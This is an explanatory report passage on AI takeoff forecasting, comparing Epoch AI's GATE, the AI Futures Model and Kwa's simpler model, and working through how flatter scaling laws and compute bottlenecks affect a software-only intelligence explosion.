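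If better prediction is enough by itself to surpass humans, progress continues past human level at the rate the scaling law predicts. Diminishing returns slow it there as much as at any other level.

The evidence up to December 2026 fits the uneven case best. Models have solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and their weakest results are in work that a program cannot score. A takeoff model should therefore assume that quality keeps rising past human level on tasks a program can score and rises more slowly on the rest, with wide uncertainty about how much of AI research falls into each group.

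## Takeoff models rebuilt in 2025: GATE and the AI Futures Model

Two large takeoff models came out after the slowdown reports of late 2024. Epoch AI released GATE, a model of the world economy, in March 2025. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research inside one leading company. Both models convert effective compute into AI ability, so lower returns to training slow the projected takeoff in both, though through different mechanisms.

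### How GATE works

The paper *GATE* (2025) describes a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's 2023 model, in which automation raises output and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. But in GATE, a hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest.

The planner runs the whole world economy and, by default, knows exactly how AI will develop. At each moment it divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. It also divides effective compute between training better AI and running the AI it already has. It maximises the benefit people get from consumption over time, discounted at 5% a year, so it accepts lower consumption now if automation will raise later consumption enough.

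The world's stock of effective compute, C, changes as follows:

yearly change in C = (software growth rate × C) − (0.3 × C) + (new chips × software efficiency)

Better software improves every chip already installed. Each year, 30% of the chip stock wears out, and new chips add to it. Chips cost more the faster they are built. With the default settings, adding 10% of the existing stock per year raises the cost of each new chip to about a third above its base price, and adding 100% raises it to ten times the base price.

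GATE then adds inference scaling to the compute of the largest training run, C_T:

C_eff = C_T × ι^(1/m)

Here ι is the largest useful factor by which to increase the compute used to run a model, and m is how many orders of magnitude of that compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI's documentation sets ι at 100,000 and m at 2. Running a model with 100,000 times more compute is therefore worth as much as making its training run about 316 times larger.

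The result determines f, the share of tasks AI can automate. Up to a starting threshold, f stays at 10%. Above a second threshold it is 100%. In between, it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C_eff − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

By default, C_full is 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure from Cotra's biological anchors. C_start is about 10^30.6 FLOP, which is 5.9 orders of magnitude lower, and each order of magnitude between them adds about 15 percentage points of automation. Because inference supplies 2.5 orders of magnitude, automation starts to rise when the largest training run reaches about 10^28 FLOP.

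Tasks that depend on inference scaling take much more compute to run, though. If a task needs a training run ten times larger than any so far, AI can still do it, but only with 100 times the compute it would normally use. Replacing one worker on the hardest task normally takes 10^24 FLOP a year. At the limit of inference scaling, it takes 10^29, ten times all the compute available for running AI when the simulation starts in 2025.

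### Growth and investment in GATE

Economic growth in GATE rises sharply long before full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in the default simulation, output grows more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of tasks.

GATE's planner would spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, before the gains from automation arrive. It would invest this much because workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that. By comparison, the Stargate project, one of the largest AI commitments of the time, was $500 billion.

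The default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 attracted most of the criticism and astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Potlogea and Ho agree that it is far too aggressive, but reply that growth still accelerates when they add frictions. In one simulation, investors doubt that full automation is possible, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and workers can't change jobs. The economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

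This is a fair defence of the claim that partial automation can raise growth a lot. It is a weaker defence of using the model to predict takeoff speed, because even with the first two frictions the planner initially spends about 15% of world output on AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, recommends reading the results as qualitative.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, objected that GATE uses one fixed number for how much people and AI depend on each other's work, even though AI that starts out doing routine tasks for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them. The paper acknowledges this limitation and leaves it for later versions. Golub also asked why larger models should be cheaper to use, when they usually cost more per token. In GATE, a larger training run never makes AI more expensive to run, so the model can't capture the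 high running costs that limited the use of GPT-4.5.

### What lower returns do in GATE

In the earlier illustration, lowering the scaling exponent from 0.05 to 0.04 made every gap in compute 25% wider in orders of magnitude. In GATE, the same change raises the requirement for full automation from about 10^36.5 to 10^38 FLOP. The effect before full automation depends on how the user enters the change. GATE's interactive version defines the gap between the starting threshold and full automation as 55% of the distance from the largest training run of early 2025 to full automation, so raising the requirement for full automation also raises the starting threshold.

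| Effective compute, including inference | Default | Full automation at 10^38, same start | Full automation at 10^38, gap kept at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 | 32% | 27% | 20% |
| 10^34 | 62% | 52% | 47% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% | 82% | 80% |

Davidson's code had the opposite problem: making the hardest tasks harder brought the easiest ones forward. The middle column is the more sensible choice for a scaling law that bends only at large scale.

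Lower automation reduces output directly. Suppose AI labour is unlimited on automated tasks, people move freely to the others, and ordinary capital stays fixed. With GATE's default settings, output is (1−f)^(−1.65) times what it would be with no automation. At 10^34 FLOP, this multiple is about 5 in the default case and 3.3 in the middle column. Lower automation also makes AI labour scarcer, because more tasks depend on compute-heavy inference.

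The planner anticipates this and probably invests less at first. In a model of this kind, the discount rate on future goods is 5% plus 1.45 times the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption per person grows 10% a year, a two-year delay makes the same payoff worth about a third less today. Lower investment would slow the growth of compute and delay automation further. Davidson's model does not include this effect.

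Chip prices rise steeply as the planner buys faster, which reduces this effect. If the planner had been adding as many chips each year as it already had and cut its chip spending by a third, it would get only about 14% fewer new chips.

GATE cannot represent a run of disappointing AI models that scares off funding, which many people feared in late 2024. Its optional setting for investor uncertainty lets investors worry that automation will stop at, say, 30% of tasks, but in the simulation automation always continues to the highest level they thought possible. Investors therefore never learn that they were too optimistic.

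### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) leaves out the wider economy and follows a company's software research through a series of milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the company's human coders, using 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also match the company's best researcher at judging what to work on, using 1% of its compute |
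| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional |

The forecasters estimate the date of the first milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizon as effective compute grows and guessing how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last.

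Suppose AI must go from a four-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, about a year of work. That is nine doublings, and suppose the first takes 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If the others take the same, the total is 2.7 orders of magnitude, or 32 months at one order of magnitude a year. If each doubling takes 10% less than the one before, the total is 1.8, or 22 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 4.1, or 49 months. In this example, diminishing returns to training would make each doubling take more effective compute than the last.

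After that, research speed depends on coding labour (from people and AI) to turn ideas into experiments, compute to run them, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. This research improves software efficiency, though new ideas get harder to find. Better software and more training compute then raise effective compute, which improves both coding and taste. Once coding is automated, extra coding labour helps less and less because compute limits how many experiments can be run, and taste becomes the main source of further acceleration.

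### Its takeoff forecast and the effect of compute

The group's earlier takeoff forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. For each step between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take alone, then simulated how much AI would shorten that time. They held compute fixed. In the median case, each doubling of AI's boost to research speed took about 70% as long as the previous one.

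In the new model's median case, if improving taste were the only source of acceleration, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months at the old ratio and 45 months at the new one. The forecasters are very unsure about this ratio. In 38% of their simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, which they call a taste-only singularity.

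With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production.

Flatter returns to training would slow the growth of taste. The ratio of 1.2 comes from a simple formula:

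2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

The numerator reflects how fast ideas get harder to find, and the denominator reflects how fast taste improves. If the scaling exponent fell from 0.05 to 0.04 and taste improved a fifth less with each tenfold increase in effective compute, 0.248 would become about 0.198 and the ratio about 1.5. The same five doublings would take 79 months. Growing compute and better coding would shorten all these times, but the change is still large for a modest drop in the scaling exponent.

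The AI Futures Model's median date for a superhuman coder, a stricter version of the Automated Coder, is December 2031, almost five years later than a comparable version of the old model gave. AI Futures Project attributes the largest part of the delay, about two years, to a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before a superhuman coder arrives. It attributes about one year to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and another to including experiment compute in the model at all.

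During takeoff, compute matters most in the slower simulations. If better research taste alone keeps making each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last, the company can get through most of the takeoff with the chips it has. Otherwise, the intelligence explosion may stall until more chips arrive.

In the AI Futures Model, takeoff tends to be faster when automated coding arrives early. Kokotajlo isn't sure that is right, because if automated coding arrived later, far more compute would be available by then. A pretraining stall could cause such a delay, as in the earlier case of developers who fail to scale and then catch up.

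The main objection to the model is that it depends on the time horizon. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that changing only the setting for how much harder each doubling of the time horizon gets could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The forecasters defend accelerating growth in the horizon by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, a point an ordinary exponential never reaches. When Kokotajlo tried an ordinary exponential, his date moved five years later, to 2034, but with the faster doubling time seen since 2024 it was 2030. He says he is nervous about relying so much on one trend and would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, if good data existed. His reply makes a date as late as 2049 look less likely, but the choice of trend still matters more than most of the model's details.

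The forecasters moved their dates earlier within months. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a news report on their first quarterly update of 2026.

### Kwa's eight-parameter version

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was hard to understand and too sensitive to the time horizon. In February 2026 he published a version with eight, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has two equations:

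growth rate of S = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln(CS) − ln E)))

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. L is divided by 1−f because researchers move to the tasks AI can't do, as in Davidson's model. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly f rises with effective compute.

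Kwa assumed that the automated fraction, f, was between 25 and 50% in January 2026 and would never quite reach 100%. He left out research taste and any acceleration in the time horizon. Even so, the median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher.

Most of that increase comes from compute. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, so 99% automation multiplies labour per remaining task by 100 but research output by only about 2.6. He projects that compute will grow roughly a thousandfold by 2035, which multiplies output by about 100.

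Lower returns to training mean a lower v. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50 to 73% automation takes about 17 times the effective compute. If every step took 25% more orders of magnitude, as in the earlier illustration, 1/v would be about 3.6 and the same step would take about 35 times. Getting from 37.5 to 99% would take 7.9 orders of magnitude, up from 6.3. In Kwa's sensitivity test, the median date is about 2036 when 1/v is 3.6, so a modest flattening would delay it by three or four years.

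He still expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or progress hits a wall. By a wall he means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and labs find no new architecture or anything else worth scaling. A pretraining plateau alone wouldn't count as a wall, since labs have already added reinforcement learning and longer inference. But METR can't easily test the model against the past, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

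Kwa returned to the subject later in 2026 in a post that starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in an earlier period. In his simple model, an eightfold gain across all research work would mean that AI could already do 87.5% of it, far above the 25 to 50% he assumed for January. Merged code is only one part of research, and more of it doesn't mean proportionally more progress, so the true share is probably much lower. Kwa says that the post's assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

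### Economic and research takeoff

The two larger models measure different transitions. GATE tracks the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do, and its most dramatic result is growth above 30% a year. The AI Futures Model covers the progression from automated coding to superintelligence and doesn't calculate economic output. Growth could therefore be explosive by GATE's standard while AI still couldn't do a third of the economy's tasks. By the AI Futures Model's standard, takeoff could be over before the economy had changed much if one company reserved its best systems for research.

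The two models also differ in how AI speeds up AI research. In GATE, research depends on money, so automation helps it only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho say that software could therefore improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000%. GATE thus rules out a software-only intelligence explosion by construction. In the AI Futures Model, AI does the research directly, and a company can get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

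The two models also treat inference scaling differently. GATE counts a task as automatable even if running the AI costs 100,000 times the normal amount. The AI Futures Model limits how much compute an Automated Coder may use, so a system that could replace human coders only at enormous cost wouldn't qualify. If pretraining returns fell and labs compensated with longer inference, automation would still rise in GATE, though most of it would be too expensive to use at first. The AI Futures Model wouldn't reach its milestones until the cost came down.

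The AI Futures Model is better suited than GATE to studying the speed of AI progress itself, because AI is likely to affect AI research well before it transforms most other work. GATE is more useful for studying whether anyone will keep paying for larger training runs, which the AI Futures Model takes as given.

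## The software-only intelligence explosion and what flatter scaling does to it

Effective compute grows through better chips and better software, and by 2025 forecasters had reason to expect a smaller contribution from chips. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that frontier training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, but guessed that 3.5-fold was more likely from then on. One reason was that low returns to pretraining were pushing companies towards reinforcement learning, which is slower to scale up. The post expected growth to slow further by around 2029, because investors would be unwilling to spend more or chip factories would run out of capacity. AI chips already used about 15% of factory capacity, so that share could double fewer than three times.

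The same post put algorithmic progress at about 4.5-fold a year, which combines with 3.5-fold hardware growth to multiply effective compute by about 16 a year. At that rate, developers would cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in 3.3 years. If training compute stopped growing and algorithmic progress continued at the same rate, they would need 6.1 years. But that rate would change if AI were doing the research. Takeoff speed would then depend on whether AI could improve its own algorithms faster than further improvements became harder to find. If it could, progress would accelerate on a roughly fixed stock of chips, which forecasters call a software-only intelligence explosion.

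### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A gives the same result for half the compute. Most models of the explosion borrow an equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) R^m

R is the research input, meaning the amount of research work going on. The constant b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m sets how much extra research helps. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

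growth rate of A = A^(−b) R^m

With a constant research staff, this rate falls as A rises, so a company has to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. In suitable units R equals A, and

growth rate of A = A^(m−b)

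The ratio r is defined as m/b. If r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential. If r is below 1, progress continues but its growth rate falls.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the one before. When m is 1, b equals 1/r. If r is 1.2, the multiplier is 2^(−1/6), or about 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If r is 0.8, it is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, so each doubling takes about 19% more time. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

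| r | Months to a 1,000-fold gain | Months to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 162 |

At 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than 9.2 months, however many there are, so the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good within that time. In reality, software would approach some limit first. At 0.8 there is no explosion, but software still improves 1,000-fold in two years, more than twice as fast as under human researchers, who improve it 4.5-fold a year. Whether the value is above or below 1 makes much more difference to the time needed for the second 1,000-fold gain than for the first.

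A lower m weakens the acceleration without changing the threshold. With r at 1.2 and m at 0.5, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last instead of 11%.

### Forethought's estimates

The research nonprofit Forethought published two papers in 2025 that put numbers on this. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r from the historical record. Their method follows from the equation. If software has been improving at a steady rate, A^(−b)R^m has stayed constant, so b times the growth rate of A must equal m times the growth rate of R. Rearranging gives

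r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

If research input doubles once a year and efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, r is 1.5. Eth and Davidson compared the two growth rates in several areas of machine learning and computer science and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research input, which would put r above 1.

That left open how far an explosion would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated this with a simulation that has three uncertain inputs.

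| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |

They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Since a year of progress is a tenfold gain in effective compute, these would be gains of over 1,000-fold and over 10 billion-fold, all from software.

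The middle values roughly match the example above. If efficiency doubles every eight months with human researchers, an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to one month. With only a twofold speed-up, the first doubling takes four months, and even at an r of 1.2 the 1,000-fold gain takes 25 months instead of 6.3. The initial speed-up therefore deserves as much scrutiny as r, though it gets less. Both ranges also rest heavily on judgment, so the 60% reflects Davidson and Houlden's beliefs about the inputs rather than a measured frequency. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay, is more sceptical and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at roughly 15%.

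### What a compute multiplier buys when returns are flatter

Forethought measures "years of progress" in effective compute rather than in how much more a model can do. If a tenfold increase in compute adds less capability than it used to, a tenfold gain in efficiency also adds less.

In the scaling law L(C) = E + kC^(−a), making training M times as efficient has the same effect as multiplying C by M, so the part of the loss that compute can remove is multiplied by M^(−a). Redwood Research guesses that each tenfold gain in efficiency adds 1.2 standard deviations of ability on the scale of human professionals. If that guess holds for an exponent of 0.05, and the ability added is proportional to the exponent, then a tenfold gain adds 0.96 standard deviations at an exponent of 0.04.

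| Gain in software efficiency | Removable loss eliminated, a = 0.05 | Removable loss eliminated, a = 0.04 | Ability gained, a = 0.05 | Ability gained, a = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 29% | 24% | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Million-fold | 50% | 42% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 10 billion-fold | 68% | 60% | 12.0 | 9.6 |

Ability rises less in the rows with flatter scaling laws, even though the explosion in efficiency is the same in every row. A forecaster could not detect this difference from the efficiency figures alone.

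With the flatter scaling law, a company needs about a 5,600-fold improvement to gain the 3.6 standard deviations that used to take 1,000-fold. The resulting delay depends on r. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 1.2, so that each doubling is faster than the last, the total time rises only from 6.3 months to 7.0. If r is 0.8, so that each doubling is slower than the last, it rises from 24 months to 40.

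The exchange rate is very uncertain. Redwood Research based its figure of about one standard deviation per tenfold gain mainly on language models, but comparisons of human brain size and IQ suggested two to six, and the training of AlphaGo Zero suggested two to four. If ability above human level rises by more than 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold gain, the explosion could be as large as Redwood Research expected even with a noticeably flatter scaling law.

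Flatter returns also don't reduce every benefit of efficiency. With an algorithm that is 100 times as efficient, a company can train a model as good as its old one using a hundredth of the compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model is about a tenth of the size, so the same chips can run about ten times as many copies, whatever the value of the exponent a.

With a flatter scaling law, the company could still run nearly as many AI researchers as before, but each would improve less. Redwood Research imagines starting with 20,000 copies that each work at 50 times human speed, and reaching 20 million at 200 times human speed after a million-fold gain. That equals the labour of about 4 billion people. With flatter scaling, the workforce could be as large, but its members would be 1.4 standard deviations less able than expected.

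This loss of ability could weaken the feedback loop. The derivation above counted only the number of AI researchers. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill object to this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, pointing out that an unlimited supply of GPT-2s would arguably have little impact on the world. If the research input instead rises as A^c, where c covers both the number and quality of AI researchers, the growth rate of A becomes A^(cm−b), and progress accelerates if c times r exceeds 1.

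When c times r is close to the threshold of 1, a modestly flatter scaling law can turn accelerating progress into slowing progress. Redwood Research guesses that the extra copies and speed from each tenfold gain in efficiency make 3.75 times as much labour available. Suppose that the extra 1.2 standard deviations also make each copy four times as productive. Research input then rises 15-fold for each tenfold gain, so c is 1.18. If r is 0.9, c times r is 1.06, and progress accelerates slowly. With the flatter scaling law, the improvement in quality makes each copy only about three times as productive. Then c is 1.06, c times r is 0.95, and progress slows down.

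Ho and Whitfill don't claim to know whether quality strengthens or weakens the loop overall. The returns to intelligence in research might be extremely high, which would strengthen it. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so r would be lower if it were measured in intelligence.

All of this assumes that new algorithms shift the scaling curve sideways without changing its slope. An algorithm that raised the exponent from 0.04 back to 0.05 would save compute and also make every later compute multiplier yield a quarter more improvement. The Transformer had this kind of effect, but such algorithms seem to be rare. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total perhaps tenfold.

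### Gains that need not lower pretraining loss

Reinforcement learning, better data and better tools can make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text. A flatter pretraining scaling law doesn't directly reduce these gains, but it distorts how forecasters count them.

Suppose a new training method adds 5 points to a model's capability score. If ten times the pretraining compute would have added 10 points, the method is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.2. If ten times the compute would have added only 5 points, the same method is equivalent to a multiplier of 10, and if only 2.5 points, a multiplier of 100. Measured software progress can therefore speed up simply because extra compute adds less capability, even if new methods improve models no more than before. A forecaster who converted the multiplier of 100 back to points at the old rate of 10 points per tenfold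 increase in compute would expect 20 points from a method that adds 5.

Redwood Research noted in May 2025 that effective compute becomes more confusing to reason about once pretraining scaling seems to have stopped working. It judged that total algorithmic progress had been faster than the usual estimate of threefold a year, while progress on loss alone had probably been slower than that. It makes more sense to model the returns to each source of gains separately.

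Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve. Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies could use about 30 times more with their existing chips. It expected performance on tasks such as software engineering to keep rising steadily with each tenfold increase in compute for at least two or three orders of magnitude. During a software-only explosion, companies would soon use up that 30-fold increase, and further gains would have to come from more efficient methods. How much those methods improved performance would depend on the slope of the reinforcement learning curve, which could be steep even if the pretraining curve were nearly flat.

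Some data improvements reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability without raising the highest level available. Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is an example. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. That multiplier of more than 30 depends on someone having already trained the larger model. An intelligence explosion built on distillation would therefore produce many low-compute copies of existing models but few models that are more capable.

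Other data, such as new tasks for reinforcement learning, does raise the best ability available, and then it matters who makes it. If companies pay people to write the tasks, the supply grows with spending, much as the stock of chips does, and faster AI researchers don't increase it much. If AI can write good tasks, data becomes part of the feedback loop. Redwood Research considered it an open question where the tasks for models like o3 came from.

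Tools had contributed least, including scaffolding, which is software that manages a model's steps and gives it access to other programs. Redwood Research thought scaffolding had added very little to general software engineering by May 2025, though it might become important once AI systems were constantly building new scaffolds for one another. A tool's value hardly depends on the scaling exponent. For example, a program that runs a model's code and reports the errors is useful whether or not the next base model has a lower loss.

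How much a flatter pretraining law reduces the gains from an explosion therefore depends on how much of the progress comes from lower loss. Ivanov found that about half of the progress in open-weight models came without lower loss. If the same were true during an explosion, the fall in the exponent from 0.05 to 0.04 would reduce the total gain in ability by about a tenth, instead of the fifth shown in the table.

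### Whether past data can reveal r

Sceptics doubt that anyone can estimate r well enough to tell whether it is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill's own attempt to estimate it supports this doubt. Counting published papers as the research input, they got central values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were very wide and they don't trust the data.

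Research inputs are hard to measure because ideas spill over between fields. Language models rely on residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the research that improved them. Ho and Whitfill's other measure of input, the staff and computing power of OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, leaves out everything the company learned from academics. Including academic research could strengthen the case for an explosion. It has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies, so counting it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

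Their OpenAI figures show how sensitive the answer is. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, research input grew about 3.2-fold. Software efficiency grew about threefold, according to the estimate they used. The ratio of the growth rates, in natural logarithms, is

r = ln 3.0 / ln 3.2 ≈ 0.96

The Epoch AI essay says threefold is too low and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Substituting tenfold raises r to about 2. Ho and Whitfill also argue that if experiments need compute and the supply of chips is fixed, their estimates of r should be cut to about a third, which would lower 0.96 to 0.32 and 2 to about 0.67. The same company's records are therefore compatible with anything from progress that soon fizzles out to a rapid explosion, depending on the yearly rate and on whether a fixed chip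 supply limits experiments. Nobody has tested either assumption properly. Some of the difference between threefold and tenfold may come from flatter pretraining returns, which inflate the multipliers for reinforcement learning and better data.

The equation itself is also a concern. Economists wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters now apply it to inputs that grow by orders of magnitude. It also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Real researchers have to wait for one experiment to finish before they design the next. Ho and Whitfill mention a version by the economist Phil Trammell that removes this flaw but is harder to fit to data.

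Past software gains also came while training runs were growing. Some algorithms work better in larger runs, so the historical growth rate may include gains that a company with a fixed stock of chips would not get. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this inflates r but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare new algorithms with ones only a few months old. In his made-up example, a year's new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones when the company tests them in a larger training run, and 2.5 times at the old scale.

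That correction would lower r by about a quarter. Davidson is right that this is small next to the other uncertainties, but it would take Forethought's middle value from 1.2 to about 0.9. The estimate is so close to the threshold between acceleration and slowdown that small corrections can change the forecast.

Other sceptics think the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he still expects very rapid progress and says he could be wrong.

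The sceptics' objections arguably widen the range of plausible values for r more than they lower it. Missing academic research and outdated estimates of software progress both make r look too low, while fixed compute and growing training runs make it look too high. A fair reading of the evidence puts r near 1, with an uncertainty of at least a factor of three in each direction. A software explosion is therefore quite possible, but there is little support for treating it as the default.

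Ho and Whitfill prefer running experiments to reanalyzing the old data. For instance, companies could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how many useful algorithms each group finds. Other evidence comes from measuring AI's current effect on research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. A faster pace at one moment is mainly evidence about the initial speed-up in Forethought's simulation. To estimate r, researchers would need to see whether that speed-up keeps growing as the software improves.

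## Limits on software progress when compute stops growing

Every historical estimate of r comes from years in which AI companies were also adding chips and finding more data. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the number of chips stays fixed, and software progress could slow for three reasons. AI researchers may lack the compute to test their ideas. New algorithms may save little compute unless training runs keep growing. And some of the gains that forecasters attribute to software may come from better data, which AI may be unable to keep improving.

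### Experiment compute

How badly a fixed stock of chips would hold back research depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity formula, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI companies:

R = (gK^s + (1−g)L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ−1)/σ

R is research input, K is experiment compute, L is research labour from people and AI, and g is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a company swaps between compute and labour. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, the company uses about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^g L^(1−g).

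Suppose K and L both start at 1, g is one half, and AI then multiplies labour while compute stays fixed. Research input rises as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 |

Below 1 there is a ceiling, because no amount of thinking makes up for the missing experiments. Above 1 there isn't.

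The condition for acceleration therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r still only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, (1−g) times r has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill use this case when they cut r to a third of its value, with compute's weight, g, set to two-thirds. If σ is below 1, software accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and in that case a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

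At first nobody had an estimate of σ for AI research. Epoch AI used economists' estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a value this low would make a software explosion fizzle out. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that factories are a poor guide and that σ for AI research is probably closer to 1. With equal weights, the ceiling is a fivefold gain at 0.7 but a 512-fold gain at 0.9, so at the higher value the bottleneck would arrive only late in the explosion.

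Applying the formula to a fixed staff with growing compute also casts doubt on the low value of σ. If σ were 0.7, a company with today's staff and one abacus could replace the abacus with unlimited data centres and increase its research input only fivefold. Economists' estimates of σ come from modest changes and probably don't hold for changes this large.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed with the price of compute relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of research spending grew. Companies behave like this when compute can easily replace people, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

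The other version counts experiments near the size of the company's largest model instead of raw compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger, one frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on these experiments as they get more expensive apparently can't do without them. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

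We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later review, cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% went to experiments. A wrong ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did.

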